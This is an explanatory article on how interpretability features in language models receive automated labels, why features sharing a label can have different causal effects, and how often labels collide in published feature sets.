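# Interpretability features with the same label and different causal roles

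## How the parts of a language model get their labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. A large language model contains many internal elements, or units, and researchers often begin studying what they do by giving each one a short description, or label, such as "cities", "browser developer tools" or "the name 'Max'". A unit may be a single neuron or a feature, which is a pattern that a second, smaller network has learned to detect in the language model's activity. Labels make a model searchable, so an engineer worried about deception can look for units labelled "deception", then monitor them or switch them off.

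Units with the same label can do different things. One may make a behaviour more likely, another may make it less likely, and a third may have no effect on it. The way units get their labels helps explain how this can happen.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel that all the layers share. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP's hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies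 a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output vector determines what it contributes to later layers. Training sets both, and they can concern different subjects.

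### From neurons to features

Early evidence suggested that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They have usually explained them by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because the combinations then rarely interfere with each other.

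Mixing inputs in one neuron can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens after B, C or D, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

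Researchers disagree about how common mixed neurons are in current models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. On the other side, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons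 on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The dispute affects which units should be labeled more than how they are labeled, since much the same procedure works for neurons and features.

In 2023, at any rate, most researchers thought neurons were poor units, and many of them turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how active each feature is:

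$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

A decoder then adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector of the model's activations at one token. The encoder subtracts $b_d$, a constant vector that the decoder later adds back. It multiplies the result by the matrix $W_e$, whose row $i$ picks out the pattern that feature $i$ detects, and adds $b_e$, which acts as an adjustable threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature below its threshold is off. In the decoder, $d_i$ is the unit-length decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of that direction goes into the sum. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ should be close to $x$.

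Training minimises the squared error between the two vectors plus an L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of all the features and pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors from a model with 512 neurons.

A feature, like a neuron, has one set of parameters that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds. The training objective also does not involve the model's output. Bricken and colleagues note that they did not use the features' downstream effects to find them, so those effects could serve as a check afterwards.

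### The labelling pipeline

Nobody can label dictionaries of this size by hand. The automated method comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The researchers scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of texts, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

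Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features and reduced the cost of writing labels to about 200 US dollars per million features. They illustrate the method with a real feature.

The first step is to collect texts. Paulo and colleagues ran the model over ten million tokens, in stretches of 256, and recorded where each feature was active. The example feature was active in fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Some features are never active in a sample of this size. In one Gemma 2 9b SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% were never active.

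Next, a language model describes what the texts have in common. This explainer, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, received forty excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. It began its label for the example feature with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be clear but too narrow to cover the weaker ones, while excerpts from the whole range can lead to labels too broad to describe much.

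The last step is to test the label on other texts. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and some new fragments, and has to pick out those that activate the feature. For the example feature, the fragments included "We needed to go back-to" and "baritone Christopher Dylan", and the scorer answered with a one or a zero for each. Paulo and colleagues call this test detection. In a closely related test, fuzzing, the scorer receives texts with particular tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place.

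The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 account of an earlier version of the pipeline, drew fifty active texts per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and twenty inactive texts at random. Because the two groups differ in size, the detection score is a balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active texts identified}}{\text{all active texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts identified}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

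If a scorer recognises 40 of the 50 active texts and 18 of the 20 inactive ones, the label scores 0.85. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5.

A label can get a good detection score even if it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Labeling this feature "stop" causes few errors on the inactive texts, because few random texts contain the word. A different "stop" feature could therefore get the same label with a similar score. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote neuron descriptions from which a judge could predict firing with 95% accuracy. This is a large improvement on the results of 2023, but the comparison was with random text, so these descriptions may also be too broad.

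### Labels on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of open models, now provides labels of this kind. Its main labeling method for some time was *oai_token-act-pair*, an adaptation of OpenAI's method. The examples on that method's page show how much a label can depend on the model that writes it. For the same Gemma-2B feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations".

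*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a replacement that shows the explainer the texts, the tokens that came directly after the point of strongest activation, and the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. Anyone with the weights can compute the list of promoted tokens by multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. This estimates the feature's direct effect on each logit, but leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature.

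With the old method, even a strong explainer had labelled one feature "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8" because the token after the feature's peak activation was an 8 in every sampled text. Lin notes that the tokens the feature promoted had nothing to do with the number 8. So a label can rest on correlation even when it is worded as if it described what the feature makes the model do.

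A later variant, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak and the ten tokens the feature most promotes, and leaves more to the explainer's judgement. Many of the labels are short and plausible ("browser developer tools", "legal representation"), but in one case the explainer's long deliberation over possible answers appeared in place of a label. Some labels have no score to help users tell good ones from bad. For example, Neuronpedia lists one feature of Gemma-3-27B-IT with the label "concept definitions", the explainer's name, and the note "No Scores".

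### Inputs and effects

To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Steering adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the activations. An interchange intervention replaces the unit's value on one input with its value on another. For example, researchers could run the model on a sentence about frozen pizzas but give the "return" feature the value it had in "were forced to retreat".

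The label of the "return" feature came only from texts on which the feature was active, and the scorer tested it on more texts. The label may be an excellent guide to when the feature is active and still leave open whether the feature makes the model more likely to write about going back, less likely to, or neither.

The inputs that activate a unit sometimes differ visibly from the outputs it promotes. One feature on Neuronpedia has the label "the name 'Max' in various contexts", and the tokens its direction promotes most are "imus", "imil" and "imize". The label fits the input, but the direct effect is apparently to continue "Max" into a longer word such as "Maximus". Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated method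 had labeled this neuron based on its inputs, and the label does not include "John". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that causes the model to produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Researchers have known about this gap from the start. Bricken and colleagues considered a decomposition useful only if each feature's downstream effects were consistent with the description of when it is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) set out separate tests for activity and effects. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and the interventional test checks whether the neuron is a causal mediator of that concept. The standard pipeline runs only observational tests.

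OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this limitation in 2023 with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. Two neurons with these different functions could be active on exactly the same texts. They would then get the same label and score, because the label is based on the inputs that activate a neuron, not on its effects.

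## Four standards for calling two features the same

OpenAI's two imagined full-stop neurons respond to the same inputs but have different effects, so anyone who calls two features "the same" has to say in what respect. Researchers have compared features by the direction each one adds to the model's activations, the inputs that activate it, its effect on the output, and its label.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines the measures for direction, activity and effect, and proves how far each one constrains the others. It mentions agreement between labels as another notion of similarity but does not study it.

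### The definitions

As before, $x$ is the model's activations at one token, $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its unit-length decoder direction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues compare features from two SAEs trained at the same place in a model, but the formulas also apply to two features of one SAE.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions:

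$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Anyone with the SAE's weights can compute it without running the model.

Activation similarity compares the two activation patterns:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Activations are never negative, so this lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the features are never active on the same token, and 1 if one feature's activation is always a fixed multiple of the other's.

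Causal similarity needs a function $F$ that turns $x$ into some output of interest, such as the logits. $F$ stands for everything the model does after the point where the SAE reads its activations. Ablating feature $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x)$$

and the measure compares these changes for the two features:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

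A positive value means that removing either feature tends to push the output the same way, and a negative value means that the two removals tend to push it in opposite ways. The measure can therefore distinguish a feature that raises a behaviour from one that lowers it. It does not depend on the size of the effects, so a feature can have a causal similarity of 1 with another whose effect is a hundred times stronger. Causal similarity is undefined for a feature with no effect, because the denominator is zero, so finding such features requires checking the size of $e_j$ separately.

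The choice of $F$ also matters. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. One pair had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. Both features are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that comes next, which was the only token to which both gave a large weight. The negative correlation came from small, noisy weights on the rest of the vocabulary, mostly tokens that had no chance of appearing. When Bricken and colleagues instead weighted each feature's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, features that were active together mostly turned out to help predict the same tokens. A reported conflict between activity and effect may therefore come partly from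 counting thousands of irrelevant tokens. Using probabilities as the output would reduce this problem but make $F$ less linear, which matters below.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) defines when two features share a label. If $L(j)$ is the string of words that a labelling method assigns to feature $j$, then features $j$ and $k$ share a label when $L(j) = L(k)$. McCann points out that a label can be true of every feature that has it without identifying any one of them.

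Exact equality is too strict for many purposes, since "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" are different strings. Papers relax it in several ways. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) embeds each label with a sentence-embedding model and takes the cosine between the vectors. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) uses a language model to sort pairs of labels into "same", "compatible" and "different". Paraphrases count as "same", and pairs in which one label is a special case of the other count as "compatible". *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores a whole labelling method by taking the 10% of feature pairs with the lowest decoder similarity and reporting the share of them whose label similarity is in the top 10% of all pairs. If labels were unrelated to decoder directions, that share would be about 10%.

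Label similarity depends on the labeller as well as the features. Using a different explainer model can change whether two features share a label, even if the SAE stays the same. The other three measures don't depend on the labeller, though activation and causal similarity do depend on the sample of texts.

### Direction and activity can come apart

These standards can disagree even when an SAE reconstructs the model's activations perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues proved this with two small constructions.

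In one example, the activations always lie along a single direction $g$, so that $x = zg$ for some number $z \geq 0$. One feature is active when $z$ is at most 2, and the other when $z$ is above 2. Both have the decoder direction $g$, and the active feature contributes exactly $zg$. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

In the other, $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Both features have activation $z$ on every input, but one adds $zg_1$ and the other adds $zg_2$. Their sum is again exactly $x$. Decoder similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1.

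These examples show what is possible, but training may well avoid them. A sparsity penalty discourages the second arrangement because a single feature pointing along $g_1 + g_2$ would have the same effect with a total activation of about $1.4z$ instead of $2z$. It does not discourage the first, where total activation is $z$ with either one feature or two. But the first arrangement needs an unusually flexible encoder. With a standard ReLU encoder, a feature that turns on as $z$ grows cannot turn off again, so something else in $x$, such as a component that marks the topic of the text, would have to separate the two sets of inputs.

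In at least some real SAEs, the two measures agree well when decoder similarity is high. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features trained on GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between decoder and activation similarity was 0.87, where 1 would mean that each measure predicted the other exactly. This is good evidence that decoder similarity, which takes less compute, can replace activation similarity for pairs that already point roughly the same way, though it comes from only two small dictionaries.

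Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found exceptions even among nearly perfect matches. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model whose true concepts were known in advance, matched each of the 22 well-represented concepts to the feature with the closest decoder direction, and checked whether that feature was active when the concept was present. The matched feature was never active for its concept in 2 of the 22 cases in a well-trained SAE, and in 17 cases in a deliberately poor one, including some with a cosine above 0.999. One cause is that the toy model stores some pairs of concepts as exact opposites along one line. A matching rule that ignores the sign of the cosine pairs both concepts with the same feature, but that feature's activation can only be positive, so it is active for one concept and not for the other.

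Features with similar decoder directions also tend to have similar labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that mean label similarity rises steadily with decoder similarity across 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. It does not follow from these averages that features with similar labels have similar directions.

### Causal similarity as a product

Causal similarity is the standard closest to what an engineer cares about when switching off a feature. In a simple case, it splits into two parts, one that depends on when the features are active and one that depends on their effects.

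Suppose that $F$ is linear up to a constant, $F(x) = Jx + b$, where $J$ is a fixed matrix. Removing feature $j$ then changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = J\big(x - f_j(x)d_j\big) - Jx = -f_j(x)\,Jd_j$$

The vector $Jd_j$ is the feature's direction after the map to outputs. It is the same on every input, and the activation $f_j(x)$ only scales it. The average product of two features' effects is therefore

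$$\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k] = \mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]\,(Jd_j \cdot Jd_k)$$

and the average squared size of one feature's effect is $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\|Jd_j\|^2$. Putting these into the definition of causal similarity gives

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}}_{\text{activation similarity } \rho} \times \underbrace{\frac{Jd_j \cdot Jd_k}{\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|}}_{\text{cosine after the map}}$$

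A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so causal similarity must lie between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. Activation similarity therefore limits how alike, or how opposed, two features' effects can be. It is never negative, so the cosine alone determines the sign of causal similarity.

An input-side label is evidence only about activation similarity, and it is a rough guide even to that. "Plural nouns" would accurately label both a feature that is active only in algebra textbooks and one that is active only in novels, though the two would never be active together. Even if two features share a label that predicts both very well, and their activation similarity is 0.9, their causal similarity could be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. We would learn more about causal similarity from two labels that describe inputs with almost no overlap, such as "Arabic script" and "English plural nouns", because it would then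 have to be close to 0.

### A toy example

Suppose two features, A and B, are both active on plural nouns and labeled "plural nouns". For simplicity, assume the sample contains three plural nouns and only the next-word logits for "are" and "of" matter. Each unit of A's activation raises the logit for "are" by 1. Each unit of B's activation lowers the logit for "are" by 0.6 and raises the logit for "of" by 0.8. Perhaps A promotes a verb after the noun, as in "the dogs are", and B promotes a prepositional phrase, as in "the dogs of war".

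| Token | Activation of A | Activation of B | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 3 | 3 | "are" −3 | "are" +1.8, "of" −2.4 |
| scissors | 1 | 0 | "are" −1 | none |
| criteria | 0 | 1 | none | "are" +0.6, "of" −0.8 |

The products of the activations sum to 9, and the squared activations sum to 10 for each feature, so the activation similarity is 9/10, or 0.9. After the map to outputs, A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6. The causal similarity is

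$$0.9 \times (-0.6) = -0.54$$

The last two columns give the same answer directly. Only "dogs" contributes to the product of the effects, which is −3 × 1.8 = −5.4. Dividing by 10 gives −0.54.

An engineer who wanted the model to output "are" less often after plural nouns might search for this label and ablate every feature that has it. On "dogs", removing A alone lowers the logit for "are" by 3. Removing both features lowers it by only 1.2 and also lowers the logit for "of" by 2.4, which the engineer did not intend.

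Comparing the decoder directions would not necessarily have revealed the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two features with decoder directions proportional to $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the decoder similarity is 0.98. But if the later layers ignore the shared part, so that $Ju = 0$, the directions map to $\epsilon Jv$ and $-\epsilon Jv$, whose cosine is −1. Even if the later layers don't ignore $u$ completely, the cosine is negative when $Ju$ and $Jv$ are perpendicular and the later layers amplify $v$ more than ten times as much as $u$. Conversely, two perpendicular decoder directions can have exactly the same image under $J$.

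*FishBack* (2026), a study of steering, provides some practical support for making the comparison after the map. Its method measures distances by what happens at the output, then carries that measure back through the later layers to the point of steering. Across three models and ten layers, steering this way caused less unwanted change than applying the output layer's measure directly at the earlier point, although the difference was not statistically significant on Llama-3-8B.

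### One direction, separate inputs

The product formula gives an awkward result for two features with the same decoder direction and no inputs in common. Suppose the algebra feature and the novel feature add the same vector, which raises the logit for "are". Their cosine after the map is 1, but their activation similarity is 0, so their causal similarity is 0 even though both features have the same effect when active.

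The value would also be 0 if both features were active on the same tokens but one affected only "are" and the other only "of". In the linear case it is therefore better to report the value's two factors, activation similarity and the cosine after the map, separately, so that readers can tell these two situations apart.

Partial overlap produces a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for plural nouns, and another splits that feature into several narrower ones with the same direction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the broad feature and a narrow one is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m_i/m$ is the narrow feature's share of the broad feature's mean squared activation. With two equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.71 to the broad feature and 0 to the other part. With ten equal parts, the similarity to the broad feature falls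 to 0.32, even though the effect of an active feature is unchanged.

A symmetric score also doesn't show which feature contains the other. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on a small story-writing model and found a feature in each that shared the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". They distributed each feature's squared activation among its counterparts in the other SAE. Almost 99% of the first feature's total went to the second, but this amount made up only about 55% of the second's total. They caution that even a strong match of this kind does not establish that two features mean the same thing or have equal effects.

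### Which standard for which question

The algebra and novel features have an activation similarity of 0, which is the correct answer for ablation but misleading for steering. Ablating the algebra feature will not change what the model does with novels, so the two features are different for ablation. They are interchangeable for steering, because the engineer chooses the strength and adds the same vector either way. The cosine after the map is therefore the right measure for steering, and activation similarity is irrelevant. In Bal's toy model, some features that were never active for a concept could still steer it precisely.

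The right standard for monitoring is activation similarity, measured on the kind of text the monitor will see. This similarity can change with the text even when the SAEs stay the same. In one of Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments, the overall mismatch between the same five SAEs was about 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. A matching decoder direction is weaker evidence that one feature could replace another in a monitor, as Bal's silent features show.

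Decoder similarity suits questions about the dictionary itself, such as whether a second training run finds the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs features from different runs one to one by the cosine between their decoder vectors, then does the same with their encoder vectors. Requiring both pairings to agree helps avoid matching features that add the same direction but respond to different inputs.

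None of these standards is suited to testing whether a feature in one layer activates a feature in a later one, although researchers do match features across layers by decoder cosine. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature added by the next MLP together predicted a third feature after that layer. They then ablated the MLP feature. In 88.0% of the 38,125 combinations where this had a strong effect, the third feature's decoder cosine with each of the other two was below 0.7. The figure was 53.6% in a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B. A search by decoder direction alone would have missed most of these links in Pythia-160M.

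Researchers can use labels to narrow hundreds of thousands of features to a few dozen that may be relevant, then compare those using the other measures.

### Where the linear assumption fails

Real language models are not linear, so the product formula is an approximation. It can fail because $J$ changes from one input to another, or because removing a feature is too large a change for a straight-line estimate.

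When $J$ depends on the input, the ceiling changes from activation similarity to a weighted version of it, which gives more weight to inputs on which the features have large effects. Suppose A has activations 1, 3 and 0 on three tokens and B has 1, 0 and 3. Their activation similarity is 1/10. If the model is ten times as sensitive to both features on the first token as on the others, the weighted version is 100/109, or about 0.92. Two features that are rarely active together could then have nearly identical effects by this measure, provided that they are both active on the inputs where their effects are large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes features with strongly context-dependent effects, so such variation does occur in practice.

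Even on a single input, the size of the change can make a linear estimate wrong. Suvorikova and colleagues use the function $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, with a feature that contributes 1. The slope there is 1, so the linear estimate of the effect of removing the feature is −1. The true effect is $F(-1) - F(0) = -1 - K$. If $K$ is −3, removing the feature raises the output by 2 instead of lowering it by 1. They also prove a bound on the error in causal similarity for smooth functions. For each feature, the bound grows with the curvature of $F$ and the feature's typical squared activation, relative to the size of its true effect. The bound therefore allows the most error for strongly active features with small net effects.

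Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the same kind of error in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their subject was attribution patching, which uses slopes to estimate the effect of changing an internal component. They found that most of the error comes from the nonlinearity of the rest of the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so examining the component alone says little about whether to trust the estimate. They propose a reliability score for this purpose:

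$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

$M$ is a single output, such as one logit, and $\delta$ is the change to the activations, which for an ablation is $-f_j(x)d_j$. $\nabla M$ contains the first derivatives of $M$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives, so the score compares the leading error with the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound. When the score is near 1, curvature can change the estimate's size or even its sign. But the score would miss the cubic example, because the second derivative there is zero at the starting point.

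These problems may be worst in the residual stream, where many SAEs are trained. *RelP* (2025) cites Neel Nanda's earlier suggestion that slope-based estimates fail notably there because the activations are large and the model rescales the stream with LayerNorm, a nonlinear step, before it enters each layer. The original definition of causal similarity does not need the linear assumption. Computing it requires rerunning the rest of the model with each feature removed, which takes a lot of compute for a whole dictionary but is practical for a handful of features that share a label.

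## How often distinct features receive one label

A search for one label can return many features. In May 2026 McCann counted the labels on 722 SAE features from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, and found 235 different strings. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. Marks, Rager and colleagues wrote the labels by hand in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), mostly while studying how the two models choose between singular and plural verbs.

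### Features per label

Of the 235 labels, 129 belong to a single feature. The other 106 cover 593 features, so 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The table shows some of the most common labels. A site is a combination of a layer and a component, such as the MLP output of layer 3.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
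| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but the table counts sites, so there may be fewer layers. There are 101 of these features at 18 sites, so many of them come from the same SAE, and all ten "she" features are at one site. Copies of a feature in different layers therefore cannot explain all of the shared labels.

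McCann gives the average as 3.07 features per label, which is 722 divided by 235. This average counts every label once, whether it belongs to one feature or to 101. Someone who picks a feature and reads its label is more likely to land on a crowded label. If $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$ and $N$ is the total, the average for that person is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

The 15 most common labels contribute 14,588 to the sum, so the average is at least 14,588/722, or about 20. No other label has more than eight features, so the full average is between 21 and 24, counting the feature itself. Without the 101 features labeled "Plural nouns", it would be between 8 and 11.

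### How many bits a label supplies

McCann also measures sharing in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits. A label that belongs to one feature supplies all of them. A label that belongs to $n_a$ features leaves $\log_2 n_a$ bits still to find, and the average over all features is

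$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The term for "plural nouns" is 101/722 × 6.66, or 0.93 bits. Labels with only one feature contribute nothing. The terms sum to 2.85 bits, so the labels supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature.

A remainder of 2.85 bits equals a choice among $2^{2.85}$, or about seven, equally likely features. Seven is much lower than the average of 21 to 24 because the logarithm gives less weight to very large groups.

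Part of the shortfall is unavoidable with so few labels, because 235 labels can supply at most $\log_2 235$, or 7.88 bits, even if they are spread evenly over the features. The other 1.23 bits of the shortfall come from uneven use of the labels. The 70% also depends on the size of the collection. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 131,000 takes 17 bits, and the same 235 labels could supply less than half of that.

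### How far the count generalises

McCann's collection pools features from Gemma and Pythia, which are unlikely to be confused with each other even when their labels match, but pooling has little effect on the result. McCann reports that labels supply 61.8% of the bits needed to identify a feature within Gemma and 80.9% within Pythia. Given the stated subtotals of 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, a Gemma label leaves about 3.39 bits, equivalent to about ten candidates, and a Pythia label leaves about 1.55 bits, or about three candidates. The weighted average is 2.71 bits, so pooling adds only about 0.14 bits to reach the reported 2.85.

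Those subtotals add up to 747, and McCann mentions removing one duplicate, which should leave 746 features instead of 722. The gap of 24 is unexplained. Even if the missing features all had labels of their own, the share of features with a shared label would still be 79%.

The way Marks and colleagues chose the features is a bigger concern. They began with a behaviour, such as continuing "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have" rather than "has". They estimated how much each feature affected the model's choice and kept those whose effect passed a threshold. This gave a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma for this type of sentence. Many such features respond to plural nouns, as expected when the task is verb agreement. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number, and they cover 307 of the 722 features. The other two, "she" and "he", probably come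 from the circuit for a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, since many features in that circuit detected gendered pronouns or names.

Features sampled at random from a dictionary would probably share labels much less often, so McCann's figures are a poor estimate for whole dictionaries. They are still a reasonable picture of what an engineer investigating one behaviour would find, because that engineer would also be looking at a group of closely related features.

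The purpose of the labels may also have encouraged repetition. According to the *Sparse Feature Circuits* code repository, they are mainly used in a script that draws circuit diagrams, where a repeated caption helps the reader see which features belong together. McCann treats the labels as more careful and varied than a language model's would be, which seems doubtful for captions that average three words. Other people might have labeled the features differently. In the first version of the paper (2024), Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe features and noticed that they often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked syntax, such as plural nouns.

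Exact matching can understate how often features share a label, because it treats "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three labels, although together they describe 41 features in nearly the same way. It can also overstate this, because it ignores the free-text notes that accompany 70 of the features. Among the features labelled "plural nouns", for example, one note mentions algebra contexts and another mentions multiple languages. Even if every note made its feature's label unique, at least 453 features, or 63%, would still share a label, because each of the 70 features could leave at most one other feature alone with the original label.

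Marks and colleagues wrote their labels after looking at both the texts that activate a feature and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Some labels therefore describe inputs ("plural nouns") and others describe effects ("promotes plural verbs"), and both kinds of label could fit the same feature. The circuits contain features that help the model choose the right verb and features that push it towards the wrong one. McCann compared only the label strings, not the features' effects, so it is unknown how many of the 101 "plural nouns" features are of each kind.

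### Labels written by language models

McCann did not measure how often language models repeat labels, but expected them to do so even more than people do, because the models see fewer activations and write in a narrower style. Exact matching would miss paraphrases, such as Neuronpedia's labels "the plural form of nouns" for a Gemma-2-2B feature and "references to plural forms of nouns" for a Pythia-70M feature. One feature can also have several labels. For a Gemma-3-1B feature on Neuronpedia, GPT-5 wrote "plural nouns" with one method, "are" with a second, and a 20-word description of groups and lists with a third.

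*SAEExplainer*, published in June 2026, instead compares the meanings of machine-generated labels. It uses 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which form about two million pairs. It takes the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder directions, about 200,000, and measures the share whose labels are in the top 10% for similarity.

| Source of the labels | Dissimilar pairs with similar labels | Approximate number of pairs | Mean label similarity of dissimilar pairs |
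|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92% | 31,800 | 0.475 |
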